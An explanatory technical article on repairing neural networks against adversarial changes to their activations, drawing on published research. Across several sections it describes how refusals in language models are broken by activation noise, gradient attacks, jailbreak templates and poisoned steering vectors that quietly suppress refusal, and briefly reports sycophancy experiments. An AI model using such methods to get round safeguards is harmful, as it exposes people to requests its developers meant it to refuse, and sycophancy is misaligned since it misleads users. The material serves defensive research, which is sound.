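# Repairing neural networks against adversarial changes in their activations while preserving clean behaviour

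## How attacks change activations, and what a repair must do

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer uses trained weights to compute a new vector of numbers from the previous layer's vector. This new vector is the layer's activation, or hidden state. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input, often too slight for a person to notice, that makes a trained network give a wrong output. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) dates the discovery of such attacks to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues added a faint pattern to a picture of a dog and the image classifier AlexNet labelled it an ostrich. Repairing a network against these attacks means altering or extending it after training so that an attacked input gives the same output as the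 original and unattacked inputs keep the outputs they had.

Any layer splits a network into two parts. The lower part, f, turns the input x into the activation h = f(x), and the upper part, g, turns h into the output. The whole network is N(x) = g(f(x)). An activation perturbation is a vector d added to h, so the output becomes g(h + d).

Suppose the upper part of the network takes only two numbers, h₁ and h₂, as input, and computes a score of 2h₁ + h₂ for "dog" and h₁ + 3h₂ for "ostrich". A clean picture of a dog gives h = (3, 1), so "dog" wins by 7 to 6. Adding the perturbation d = (−0.5, 0.5) changes h to (2.5, 1.5), and "ostrich" wins by 7 to 6.5. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, and a tiny change to each can add up to a large change in a score.

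A correction that subtracted d at the split would undo the attack, whatever the attacker had done lower in the network. But the correction receives only the sum h + d, with nothing to mark which part is h and which is d.

### Two routes to the activations

Most attackers control only the input. Adding δ to x changes the activation h by d = f(x + δ) − f(x), where f is the lower part of the network. The attacker chooses δ, and f then determines d. For small δ the relation is roughly linear, d ≈ Jδ, where the Jacobian J contains the slope of each entry of h with respect to each entry of x. *APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) therefore describes a changed input as a constrained special case of an activation perturbation.

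The shift can also grow as it passes through the network. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) trained networks to clean attacked images before passing them to a fixed classifier. The small amount of noise left in the images grew from layer to layer until it changed the classifier's prediction. An image that looks almost restored may therefore still produce a large d near the output.

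The other route is to access the model's internals and add a chosen d directly to the activations, leaving the input unchanged. Anyone who runs an open-weight language model can do this, for instance by adding a steering vector, a fixed vector that changes the model's behaviour. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) points to two other ways to do this, through systems that insert retrieved documents as activations and through models that insert encoded images between the activations of the text. Whoever controls the retrieval pipeline or the encoder can write activations there. Someone who only supplies an image must still go through the image encoder, so that case is closer to a crafted input than Fort's description suggests.

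Writing directly to activations is a much stronger attack than substituting input tokens (words or pieces of words). By changing the activations of a single token, Fort could dictate up to about 100 tokens of the text that followed. On a model with 70 million parameters, he needed to substitute about eight input tokens to control one output token, but could do the same by changing about 1/24 of one token's activations. Per bit of information the attacker controlled, the two attacks were within a factor of two of each other in strength. Direct writing is stronger overall because it lets the attacker set many more numbers. Fort's largest model had 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by present standards.

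Writing directly to activations can also produce states that no input produces. A language model's prompts are finite strings of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the activations they produce are a countable set of points in a continuous space. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that adding a random vector to one of these points has probability zero of landing on another. The paper extends the proof to steering vectors computed from the model's own activations, which the random-vector argument doesn't cover because the vector and the points depend on the same weights. An attacker can choose a vector that forces a match at one token position, but the activations then almost surely differ again at the next.

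The theorem covers only exact matches. A prompt whose activation came very close to a written state could do the same harm. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to later work, though their experiments provide a little evidence about them. On three models of roughly a billion parameters or fewer, they tried every token in the vocabulary at the first position of a steered sequence and found none whose activation came close to the steered one. When they used the nearest tokens anyway, they mostly recovered the original prompt, and the model answered it as usual.

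No counting argument applies to images, because pixel values are close to continuous. Ren and colleagues argue that small input changes can move h only in directions that the Jacobian allows, usually a narrow part of the space. How narrow depends on the layer. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, and a late layer may have only a few hundred, so every direction may be open there. In that case, the limit on the size of δ keeps the attacker out of most states.

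Resistance to attack by one route is therefore weak evidence of resistance by the other. In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) perturbed the inner layers of image classifiers trained to withstand attacked inputs. The classifiers were far easier to fool this way than through their inputs, even though the perturbations were scaled to the shifts that attacked inputs had caused at each layer. Mishra and colleagues found the same gap in a version of the language model Llama-3-8B that had been trained under perturbed activations, a method called latent adversarial training. Forcing the reply to begin with "Here" never got the model to answer a harmful request, while writing directly to its activations succeeded on 91% of requests.

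A defence can perturb activations in training without being meant to stop an attacker who writes to them directly. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) perturb activations to prepare the model for harmful inputs that nobody has found yet. They state explicitly that they are not concerned with attackers who have access to activations.

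### Measuring attacks and defences

An attacker with no limits can always succeed by replacing the dog with a real ostrich. Most work therefore uses norm-bounded perturbations, which satisfy ‖δ‖ ≤ ε for some norm and some small ε. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one entry, the L2 norm is the ordinary length of the vector, and the L0 norm counts the entries that changed. In most of their tests, Kumari and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The same kind of bound can apply to d, the change in activations, but people don't look at activations, so there is no natural standard for a change too small to notice.

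The bound is part of the threat model, the set of assumptions about what the attacker can do. The threat model also specifies whether the attacker knows the network completely (white-box) or knows at most the outputs it returns (black-box), and whether the attacker seeks one particular wrong output (targeted) or any wrong output (untargeted).

Three measures recur. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the network gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it gets right under a stated attack. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result, but papers count it differently. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) counts the inputs that the network gets right when clean and wrong when attacked, and divides by all test inputs. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 clean images right,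 and 30 of those 90 right under attack, its attack success rate on this count is 60%. If a bad repair then cuts the number of clean images it gets right to 50 and leaves the same 30 right under attack, the rate falls to 20%, even though the network gets no more attacked images right than before.

### Blocking, restoration and the two requirements

A repair can block an attack without restoring the clean output. In the earlier example, AlexNet took a dog for an ostrich. If the repaired classifier labels the attacked picture "cat", the repair has blocked the attack, because the attacker wanted "ostrich", but it has not restored the output, because the clean picture gave "dog". This counts as a success for the defence under targeted attack success rate but as a failure under robust accuracy. Similarly, a language model that refuses every request containing an attack string blocks the attack,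 but it does not restore the output when the underlying request was harmless and the clean model would have answered it.

The usual target for restoration is the reference output, which the original network (the backbone) gives on the clean input. The reference output is not always correct. If the backbone classifies a clean image of a dog as a wolf, a perfect restoration also returns "wolf". The clean output is still a sensible target, because the attack does not change the correct answer. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) includes in its definition that a human gives an adversarial image the same label as the clean one. Under direct writing, the correct answer stays the same because the input does not change.

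Write R for the repaired network. A full repair has to meet two requirements:

- On an attacked version of x, R gives the reference output N(x).
- On the clean input x, R also gives N(x).

A repair can meet one requirement and fail the other. Leaving the backbone unchanged meets the clean requirement perfectly but does nothing about attacks. Now suppose the attacker always adds the same d = (−0.5, 0.5) to the activations of the two-number network above, and the repair always subtracts it. Every attacked input now gives exactly its reference output. But the repair also changes clean inputs. A clean picture of an ostrich with h = (1, 1) now reaches the upper part as (1.5, 0.5), so "dog" wins by 3.5 to 3, whereas "ostrich" won by 4 to 3 before the repair.

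Liao and colleagues' denoisers show this trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness in practice. Without a denoiser, their classifier was 76.7% accurate on clean images and 14.5% accurate under the weaker of their white-box attacks. One denoiser raised accuracy under attack to 51.4% but lowered clean accuracy to 58.3%. Another kept clean accuracy at 75.3% but reached only 20.0% under attack. Both results overstate the denoisers' robustness, because the attacks targeted the classifier without the denoiser. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the repair, would be a harder test.

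Preserving clean behaviour also takes more than keeping clean accuracy steady. A repair that fixes ten old mistakes and makes ten new ones leaves accuracy unchanged but changes twenty outputs. You et al. measure the new mistakes with the negative flip rate, the share of test inputs that the network got right before the repair and wrong after it.

### Why leave the original weights alone

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) gives several reasons against retraining the network with attacked examples included. Even SqueezeNet, an image classifier with fewer than a million weights, takes days or weeks to train. The original data may be private or lost, or the owner may have had to delete it. Retraining can also change the network anywhere and introduce new faults. Fine-tuning, which continues training on a small set of new examples, takes less computation and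 needs no old data, but the network may forget what it learned from the larger set. The paper proposes that a repair should correct the network's outputs on known bad inputs and similar ones, leave its outputs on dissimilar inputs alone, and run efficiently.

A separate module is also practical because it leaves the original weights intact, and its owner can remove it later. This matters when many products run on one copy of the weights, or when an organisation has tested or certified that copy. However, the old tests do not carry over to the extended network, because the module helps produce the output.

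Freezing the backbone means that training may not change its weights. Only a small added part, the correction module, is trained. One common form is the adapter, a small network placed between existing layers that takes h as input and adds a learned adjustment to it. Another is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product BA of two thin trained matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA update of rank 8 holds 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Clean inputs also pass through the module, so even with the backbone frozen, their outputs change wherever the module adds something that the upper part responds to.

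### Two lines of work

Software engineers came to the problem from program repair, where a tool finds and patches a fault in code. They treat a wrong prediction as the bug. *PRUNE* (2025) defines the basic task as taking a set of inputs on which the network fails, together with their correct labels, and producing a repaired network that gets them right. Repair methods retrain the network, adjust chosen weights or attach a patch. A study by You and colleagues collected 36 methods and tested 16 on image classifiers under one common set-up. None of the 16 achieved the best fixing while also improving accuracy and preserving robustness, fairness and earlier correct answers. Engineers call a new failure on a case that used to work a regression, and regressions are hard to avoid completely. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) describes searching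 through 66 settings, with ten runs each, on a company's car images before finding a repair without regressions.

Machine learning researchers began by considering what an attacker could do. Their main defence, adversarial training, adds attacked examples to the training data, and they judge it by robust accuracy, the model's accuracy on attacked inputs. Attacks and defences have since improved in response to each other, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism handles every kind of attack.

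Most repair methods correct ordinary mistakes, and only a minority still target attacks. In *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness via Synthesis of Repair Programs*, Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen insert a few lines of arithmetic between the lower and upper parts of an image classifier and leave its weights unchanged. For example, one instruction replaces the 3rd entry of the activation with the 100th plus a constant. Attacks tend to disturb some entries much more than others, so a less disturbed entry can replace a more disturbed one if the two normally vary together. The classifier should label each training image correctly both when it is clean and when it is attacked, but these requirements often conflict, so they search for the program that satisfies as many as possible. They report an average gain of 40% in robustness and a loss of about 1% in clean accuracy. Their attackers could only send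 inputs and read the resulting scores, and could not write to the activations.

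## Specifying the attack, the layer and the behaviour to keep

The designer of a repair must decide, before any training, which attacks it should undo and which behaviour it should preserve. For a language model, the specification must name tokens as well as layers, because the model computes a separate activation for every token at every layer. In a transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models, each layer adds its result to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Most direct attacks add their perturbation to this same vector.

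Write h(ℓ, t) for the activation at layer ℓ and token t. A simple specification of the attack names a set of layers, a set of tokens and a limit ρ. At each of those places, the attacker may add any vector d that satisfies

‖d‖ ≤ ρ‖h(ℓ, t)‖

where ‖·‖ is the L2 norm, or length. Someone who controls a retrieved document stored as activations can write only at that document's tokens, at the layer where they enter the model. Someone who runs the model can write anywhere, including at each token of the reply as the model produces it.

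Whether a defence holds can depend on how many layers the attacker can reach. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Mancelle-3B, a language model that takes steering signals through a separate channel that prompt text cannot overwrite. Steering through this channel kept 92% of its effect when another language model searched for prompt endings to cancel it, and 81% when the attacker could optimise a few continuous vectors placed after the prompt. When the attacker could also set vectors that feed directly into 14 of the model's layers, the attack removed most of the steering.

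### Size relative to the activation

The same absolute limit on ‖d‖ allows different relative changes in different models, because their activations differ in length. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, added vectors to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to shift their answers to moral questions, and divided the length of each vector by the mean length of the activations at the layer where it was added. In the Qwen model that mean was about 430, so a vector of length 60 had a relative size of 60/430, or 0.14. In the Llama model a vector of length 2 had the same relative size, so the mean activation length was about 14. If the two vectors were swapped, the one added to the Llama model would be more than four times as long as its mean activation, and the one added to the Qwen model would be about 0.5% as long as its mean activation.

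The scale of activations can differ even between copies of the same model. Shi gives a length of about 50 for 16-bit models and attributes the rise to 430 to storing the weights in four bits. A vector of length 60 would have a relative size of 1.2 in the 16-bit copy.

Papers differ in which activation length they use to define a perturbation's relative size. Castillo and colleagues divide by the median length in the residual stream, which a few tokens with unusually long activations do not inflate. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the added vector to the length of each token's activation. Suppose the median length is 20 and the relative size is 0.5. The median rule adds a vector of length 10 to every token, which is 100% of the length of an activation of length 10 but 5% of one of length 200. The per-token rule adds vectors of length 5 and 100 to those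 two activations. The median rule fits an attacker who adds one fixed steering vector everywhere, while the per-token rule fits one who computes a new perturbation for each token.

Some attacks transform the activation instead of adding a vector to it, for example by rotating it through an angle the attacker sets. The definition of d still covers them, since any changed activation h′ gives d = h′ − h. Rotating h by an angle θ gives a d of relative size 2 sin(θ/2), which is about 0.52 for 30 degrees.

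The effect of a change in activations depends on its direction as well as its size. In Shi's experiments on the Qwen model, a vector of length 40 along the direction that separates two styles of moral question moved the model's preference between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" by 1.7 on a logarithmic scale. Two random vectors of the same length moved it by 0.8 and 0.6. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) found that even parts of a single steering vector can have very different effects. They isolated the parts along which the model's loss curves most sharply, which held only 1–5% of the vector's squared length. Steering along these parts alone pushed behaviour the wrong way in every condition tested, at rates of 53–100%.

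The sharp part has 4% of the squared length, or a fifth of the length, so it is small but not negligible. An attacker limited to perturbations of a fixed size can put the whole perturbation in the worst direction, so random perturbations of the same size are a weak test.

### How easily changed activations break refusals

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker with access to activations will often want to undo this. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how well refusals survive changes to activations and collected the successful attacks into a benchmark, ASABench. They ran each of 100 harmful requests once for every layer of a model, adding random noise to that layer's activation before each token of the reply. They rescaled the noise so that its entries had the same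 mean and spread as those of the activation it changed. Across 12 open models, this gave 43,200 runs. Another language model, QwQ-32B, judged whether each reply was unsafe.

They also tried a stronger version that computes the gradient of the loss on a compliant opening to the reply with respect to each entry of the activation, keeps only the signs of these gradients, and rescales the result as before. In the table, "any layer" is the share of requests for which the attack worked on at least one layer, and "peak layer" is the success rate at the layer where the attack worked most often.

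| Model | Random, any layer | Random, peak layer | Gradient, any layer | Gradient, peak layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, base | 96% | 55% | 100% | 73% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 89% | 45% | 100% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 99% | 69% | 99% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 96% | 41% | 99% | 82% |

The any-layer figures overstate what a single attempt achieves, because they give the attacker 28 tries per request in the Qwen models and 32 in the Llama models. If each of 28 layers failed independently on 10% of requests, the any-layer rate would be 95%. Real layers tend to fail on the same requests, which reduces this effect, but the peak-layer rate is still the better guide to a single attempt. The peak-layer rate also varies with the random seed. When Gu and colleagues repeated the random attack on the instruction-tuned Llama model with three seeds, it was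 42%, 56% and 65%. The gradient attack's 82% is still higher, but the gap is smaller than it appears in the table.

These perturbations are large relative to the activation, although Gu and colleagues call them small. A vector with n entries, mean μ and standard deviation σ has a squared length of n(μ² + σ²), so noise that matches the activation's mean and standard deviation is exactly as long as the activation. Its relative size is 1, about seven times the size Shi used. The experiment shows that refusals often fail under noise this large, but not how often they fail under noise a tenth as large.

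The rescaling does keep the text readable. Without it, the perplexity of the instruction-tuned Llama model's replies, a measure of how improbable the text is, rose from 886 to more than 600,000. With it, perplexity was 702. The Qwen models hardly needed the rescaling, and Shi's figures suggest this is because their activations are longer. Unscaled noise in a model of this width has a length of about 60, which is several times the length of a Llama activation but close to that of a Qwen activation at 16-bit precision. This comparison is rough because activation lengths vary between layers.

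The success rates also depend on which model judges the replies. On a sample of 100 replies, QwQ-32B agreed with human labels 79% of the time, compared with 69% for DeepSeek-v3 and 62% for GPT-4. Even a judge that mislabels one reply in five can easily shift a success rate by several points.

For ASABench, Gu and colleagues kept only the cases in which the original reply was safe and the perturbed one unsafe. This left 4,862 cases from eight models, 60% for training a repair and 40% for testing it. On the test cases, the pattern of weak layers differed between models. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B had a failure rate of 35% both at its peak layer and at the worst of the nearby layers on either side. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, the rate was 36% at layer 14 and 20% at the layer just before it. A repair at one layer looks more plausible for the Qwen model, but its weakest layer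 can change. After layer-wise adversarial patch training, which trains the model under the same kind of noise, the weakest layer was 19.

Steering vectors can change how often a model refuses harmful requests even when nobody intends an attack. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested vectors for a range of behaviours and found that they changed the success rate of harmful requests in every model, typically by less than 15 percentage points. When the request was also placed in a standard jailbreak template (a prompt written to get round refusals), the success rate often rose by more than 30 points for some behaviours. A specification should therefore state whether the attacker may combine a crafted prompt with a change to the activations, because a repair that withstands each alone may fail against both together.

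### Poisoned steering vectors

Most attackers have no write access to other people's models, but they can publish a steering vector and wait for someone to use it. Hobbyists and researchers already share these vectors on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, and llama.cpp, a widely used program for running open models, can load one with a single option.

The usual way to make a steering vector is to collect texts with and without some property, such as being in Spanish, and subtract the average activation of one group from that of the other. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, showed that an attacker can change the vector's direction by rewording 4–6% of the tokens in those texts. The resulting vector still steers the model toward Spanish, but it also points partly along the direction that suppresses refusal. A user who checks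 the vector by recomputing it from the published texts will get an exact match, because the attacker altered the texts themselves.

The study tested four properties on each of two models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. With poisoned vectors, the models complied with 20–55% of harmful requests, 19 to 51 percentage points more than with clean vectors at the same strength. On harmless prompts, the advertised property appeared about as often as before, changing by at most 11 points. In seven of the eight cases, the poisoned vector was between 0.96 and 1.2 times as long as the clean one, so a limit on relative length would not have caught it.

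The defence removes the part of the vector that lies along the refusal direction. If r̂ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the user replaces v with

v − (v · r̂) r̂

which is orthogonal to r̂, meaning at right angles to it. This recovered about 82% of the gap between poisoned and clean vectors on average. If a clean vector allowed 5% of harmful requests and a poisoned one 55%, for instance, recovering 82% of the gap would bring the rate down to 14%. The advertised property changed by at most 9 points, which makes sense geometrically. Even the most strongly tilted vector had a cosine of 0.59 with the refusal direction, so about 81% of its length remained after the projection.

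Unlike a correction module, this defender can inspect the vector d by itself before anyone adds it to h, because d arrives as a file. The defender must know the refusal direction in advance, which Aidakhmetov and colleagues estimated from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They tried an attacker who knows that users reject vectors too closely aligned with that direction and keeps the alignment below their threshold. On the one combination they tested, this attacker regained at most 9% of the original effect. They did not try attacks aimed at anything other than refusal, and projecting out one direction would do little against those.

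A different safeguard is to give outlying texts less weight when computing the averages. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, replaced part of a steering dataset with bad examples and found that the vectors mostly kept working until 10–20% of the examples were bad. Beyond that, examples chosen to represent a second behaviour could introduce that behaviour into the model. Giving outliers less weight removed most of the damage, though less reliably when the two behaviours were similar. Such methods need most examples to be sound. Aidakhmetov's attack made about 120 edits to 40 texts, with at most five per text, so it must have changed more than half of them and left no clean majority.

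A specification also has to name the tokens at which the attack adds its vector. In the main experiments with poisoned vectors, the user adds the vector only while the model reads the prompt. Aidakhmetov and colleagues repeated two cases with the vector added at every token of the reply too. Weaker vectors were then enough to raise the success rate on harmful requests by 41 and 34 points over the clean vector. A repair that acts only on prompt tokens would leave the additions during the reply in place.

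### Choosing the behaviour to keep

For a steered model, the sensible reference output is the one produced with a clean vector for the same property. Someone who downloads a vector for Spanish replies wants Spanish replies, so the unsteered model's English answer is the wrong target. A repair that cancelled every change to the activations would stop the attack, but it would also disable steering that the model's owner wants.

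The clean inputs should include those where the repair is most likely to change the model's behaviour. For a model that refuses harmful requests, these are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. ASABench cannot supply them because each of its cases starts from a harmful request. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model still answered benign requests as well as how often it resisted jailbreaks.

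Someone also has to decide how much loss of clean behaviour is acceptable. Gu and colleagues let accuracy on commonsense questions fall by up to 0.05, or one question in twenty. That may be tolerable in a general chat model, but it probably isn't in a system that an organisation has already certified for a fixed task.

### Finding where a repair can work

After specifying the attack and the behaviour to keep, the designer needs to know which layers are worth repairing. Activation patching can estimate this without any training. The designer runs the network on the clean input and stores its activations, then runs it on the attacked input and replaces the activations at chosen layers and tokens with the stored ones. If the output recovers, a repair that reproduced the clean activations at those places would have worked too.

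Irpan and colleagues used this test on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with the user. They gave Gemma 2 2B multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and counted how often the model chose a different one. It did so 49% of the time without patching, and 86% of the time when they patched every layer and every prompt token with activations from the plain question. Patching only layer 20 raised the rate to 65%, a gain of 16 percentage points, compared with 37 from patching every layer.

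Patching one layer recovers less of the gain than patching all of them because a transformer draws information from the prompt's tokens at every layer as it generates each new token of the reply. After a patch at layer 20, the later layers use clean activations for the prompt, but the earlier layers still hold the altered ones, and the user's suggestion can reach the reply through them. A designer can repeat the test on other layers and on blocks of neighbouring layers to find the smallest set that recovers most of the gain.

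The 86% estimates what perfect matching over the prompt could achieve. Irpan and colleagues attribute the remaining 14% to factual errors and to the model drawing on the user's suggestion while writing its reply, which they did not patch. The score measures only blocking, since any answer other than the user's suggestion passes. To measure restoration, the designer would compare each patched answer with the one the model gives to the plain question.

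Patching also relies on activations from the clean run, which a working repair will not have. A correction module has to estimate h from h + d, and the patching test cannot show whether h + d still holds enough information to do so. The test also doesn't measure how much a repair would harm behaviour on clean inputs, because copying a clean activation over itself changes nothing. Activation consistency training, which Irpan and colleagues built on this test, tries to make the model produce the clean activations by itself. The 86% reached by patching is not a strict upper limit, because a repair could do better, for instance by correcting the reply as well as the prompt.

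In many image classifiers, all computation passes through each layer's activation in turn, so restoring any layer's whole activation to its clean value gives exactly the clean output. Patching whole activations therefore cannot rank the layers, though patching could still rank parts of an activation.

*PatchNAS*, by Fang, Li and colleagues, uses trained probes to rank groups of layers, called stages, in an image classifier. Each stage gets a probe, a small network trained on normal images to classify the object from that stage's output. For each image the classifier gets wrong, the method calculates how strongly each probe's log-probability responds to the weights of its stage. It measures this with the Fisher information, computed here as the average squared slope over the stage's weights. For example, a stage with two weights and slopes of 0.1 and 0.3 would score (0.01 + 0.09)/2 = 0.05,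 and one with slopes of 0.4 and 0.4 would score 0.16. The method treats the stage with the highest score as the faulty one.

This calculation requires the correct label, which is unavailable when the classifier is in use. Fang and colleagues therefore train a patch gate to predict the scores from the activations alone. If the sum of the predicted scores exceeds a threshold, the gate sends the input through a small patch network at the highest-scoring stage. Other inputs pass through the original classifier unchanged. The gate separated failures from other images with an AUC above 0.9 for most kinds of noise and about 0.8 at worst, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

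Unlike patching, probes can handle inputs that have a label but no clean version to copy activations from, such as a photograph taken in fog. However, probes provide weaker evidence. A high Fisher score shows that the prediction is sensitive to a stage, but not that correcting the stage's output would fix the answer, which patching tests directly. Fang and colleagues tested the gate on 15 kinds of natural disturbance, such as fog, blur and sensor noise, but not on adversarial attacks. An attacker who knew about the gate could look for a perturbation that changes the label while keeping the predicted scores below the threshold, so that the patch never runs.

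## Writing the training objective

Training minimises a single number, so the designer adds together a loss for restoring attacked inputs and a loss for preserving clean ones.

Suppose a correction module C sits between the lower part of the network, f, and the upper part, g. When an attack adds d to the activation, the repaired network computes

R(x, d) = g(C(f(x) + d))

On a clean input, d is zero. If D measures the distance between two outputs, and N(x) is again the reference output, the objective is

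L = mean of D(R(x, d), N(x)) over attacked inputs + λ · mean of D(R(x, 0), N(x)) over clean inputs

The attacked part of the objective is the matching loss, and the clean part is the preservation loss. The weight λ sets how heavily a change on clean inputs is penalized relative to an error on attacked ones. The formula covers crafted inputs and direct writes to the activations, because both reach the module as a perturbation d.

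The reference N(x) must stay fixed during training. Otherwise, the optimiser could move N(x) towards the attacked output instead of moving the attacked output towards N(x). A network that gave the same output for every input would then have a matching loss of zero. To prevent this, programmers compute N(x) with a frozen copy of the original network and stop the gradient there.

In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) apply this objective to language models, using hidden states in place of outputs. They compute the clean activations once and store them, so each matching step runs the model only on the attacked prompt. For the preservation loss, they use the same formula on pairs that contain the same harmless prompt twice.

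A separate preservation loss can look redundant. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, retrained the image encoder of CLIP, a model that maps images and text to vectors in a shared space. Their method, FARE, changes the encoder's weights instead of adding a module. With φ₀ for the original encoder and φ for the retrained one, its loss on an image x is

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²

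The attacker can choose δ = 0, so this loss is at least the squared change in the encoder's output on the clean image. If the loss reached zero, the encoder would also give its old output on every clean training image.

In practice the loss does not reach zero, and the remaining error can affect clean inputs. *LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025) reports large drops in clean accuracy for CLIP encoders trained with the FARE loss against attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8 or 10 on the 0–255 scale. The designer can use the preservation loss to control this drop.

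### A worked example

In a small example, the upper part of a network computes the score z = h₁ + 2h₂ from the activation (h₁, h₂). The network outputs class A when z is positive and class B when it is negative. Input P has the activation (2, 0), so its score is 2. An attack adds (0, −1.5) to this activation, which lowers the score to −1 and changes the output to B. A clean input Q has the activation (−1, 1) and a score of 1, so the network also assigns it to class A.

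The module in this example can only shrink h₂, by multiplying it by (1 − a). It gives attacked P a score of 2 − 3(1 − a), which differs from the reference by 3(1 − a). It gives clean Q a score of 1 − 2a, which differs from the reference by 2a. With squared distance between scores, the objective is

L(a) = 9(1 − a)² + 4λa²

Setting the slope to zero gives −18(1 − a) + 8λa = 0, so

a = 9 / (9 + 4λ)

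The answer for attacked P is correct only if a is above 1/3, and the answer for clean Q is correct only if a is below 1/2. Both conditions hold when λ is between 2.25 and 4.5.

| λ | a | Score of attacked P (reference 2) | Score of clean Q (reference 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.08 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.60 |

At λ = 3 both answers are right, but both scores are far below their references. An attack of −1.8 instead of −1.5 would change P's answer again.

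If the attack on h₂ grows to −2.5, P needs a to be above 0.6 while Q still needs it below 0.5, so no value of λ works. The problem is the module, which shrinks h₂ whatever its sign. A module that replaced negative values of h₂ with zero and kept positive values unchanged would restore both scores exactly, with zero loss.

That module would still misclassify some clean inputs. For example, a clean input with the activation (1, −1) has a score of −1 and belongs to class B. The module changes its activation to (1, 0), which scores 1, so the answer becomes A. The preservation loss penalises this error only if the clean training set contains such inputs. Training data also mattered in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026), which applies the FARE loss to the encoders of world models, systems that predict how an environment will change. Training on images from the task itself, rather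 than a general collection such as ImageNet, was important there.

No module, whatever its form, can succeed when a clean input and an attacked one produce the same activation. Suppose an activation u arises with density p_att among attacked inputs and p_clean among clean ones, and let m be the average clean activation behind the attacked cases. If D is the squared distance between hidden states, the module output that minimises the loss at u is

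C(u) = (p_att · m + λ · p_clean · u) / (p_att + λ · p_clean)

The module returns a compromise, and a larger λ moves it towards treating u as clean. Suppose (2, −1.5) is as common among clean inputs as among attacked ones, and the attacked cases all started at (2, 0). With λ = 1 the module returns (2, −0.75), which scores 0.5. That is the right answer for the attacked inputs but the wrong one for the clean inputs. With λ = 3 it returns (2, −1.125), which scores −0.25, so only the clean inputs get the right answer.

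### Setting the weight

The useful range of λ in the example came from solving the whole problem, which nobody can do for a real network. Designers usually try several values. When Khodabandeh and colleagues added a preservation loss with a fixed λ to the FARE loss, each gain in robustness cost a lot of clean accuracy. They did better by setting a limit on how far clean outputs may move:

‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖² ≤ ρ‖φ₀(x)‖²

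Here ρ is the largest squared change allowed, as a fraction of the original vector's squared length. A small network takes the original encoder's output and sets a separate λ for each image. Training raises λ where the change exceeds the limit and lowers it where the change is below the limit. Setting λ per image worked much better than learning one λ for all images.

The limit ρ is easier to choose than λ because it directly sets how far a clean vector may move. In the worked example, Q's score is 1, so any ρ below 1 keeps the score above zero and preserves Q's answer. Minimising the matching loss under the limit gives a = √ρ/2, which also makes P right when ρ is above 4/9. For a real encoder, the guarantee can be weak. At ρ = 0.1, a setting Khodabandeh and colleagues use, the clean vector may move by 32% of its length. Their bound then allows its cosine with a text vector to change by up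 to 0.63, on a scale from −1 to 1.

### Choosing the distance

In this objective, D can compare final labels, the scores that determine them, the probabilities computed from those scores, or hidden states. The choice affects how the repaired network is allowed to change.

Training the network only to match labels permits the most change, because any scores are acceptable as long as the correct class scores highest. This is harmless if only the label is used, but many systems also use the network's other outputs. TeCoA, an earlier method for making CLIP robust, trains the encoder to give attacked ImageNet pictures their correct ImageNet labels. Schlarmann and colleagues identify two problems with this. The loss involves only ImageNet's classes, so training can distort how the encoder represents everything else. The loss also depends only on the angle between image and text vectors, so training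 can change an image vector's length arbitrarily. Larger systems that take the whole vector as input then receive vectors unlike those they were trained on.

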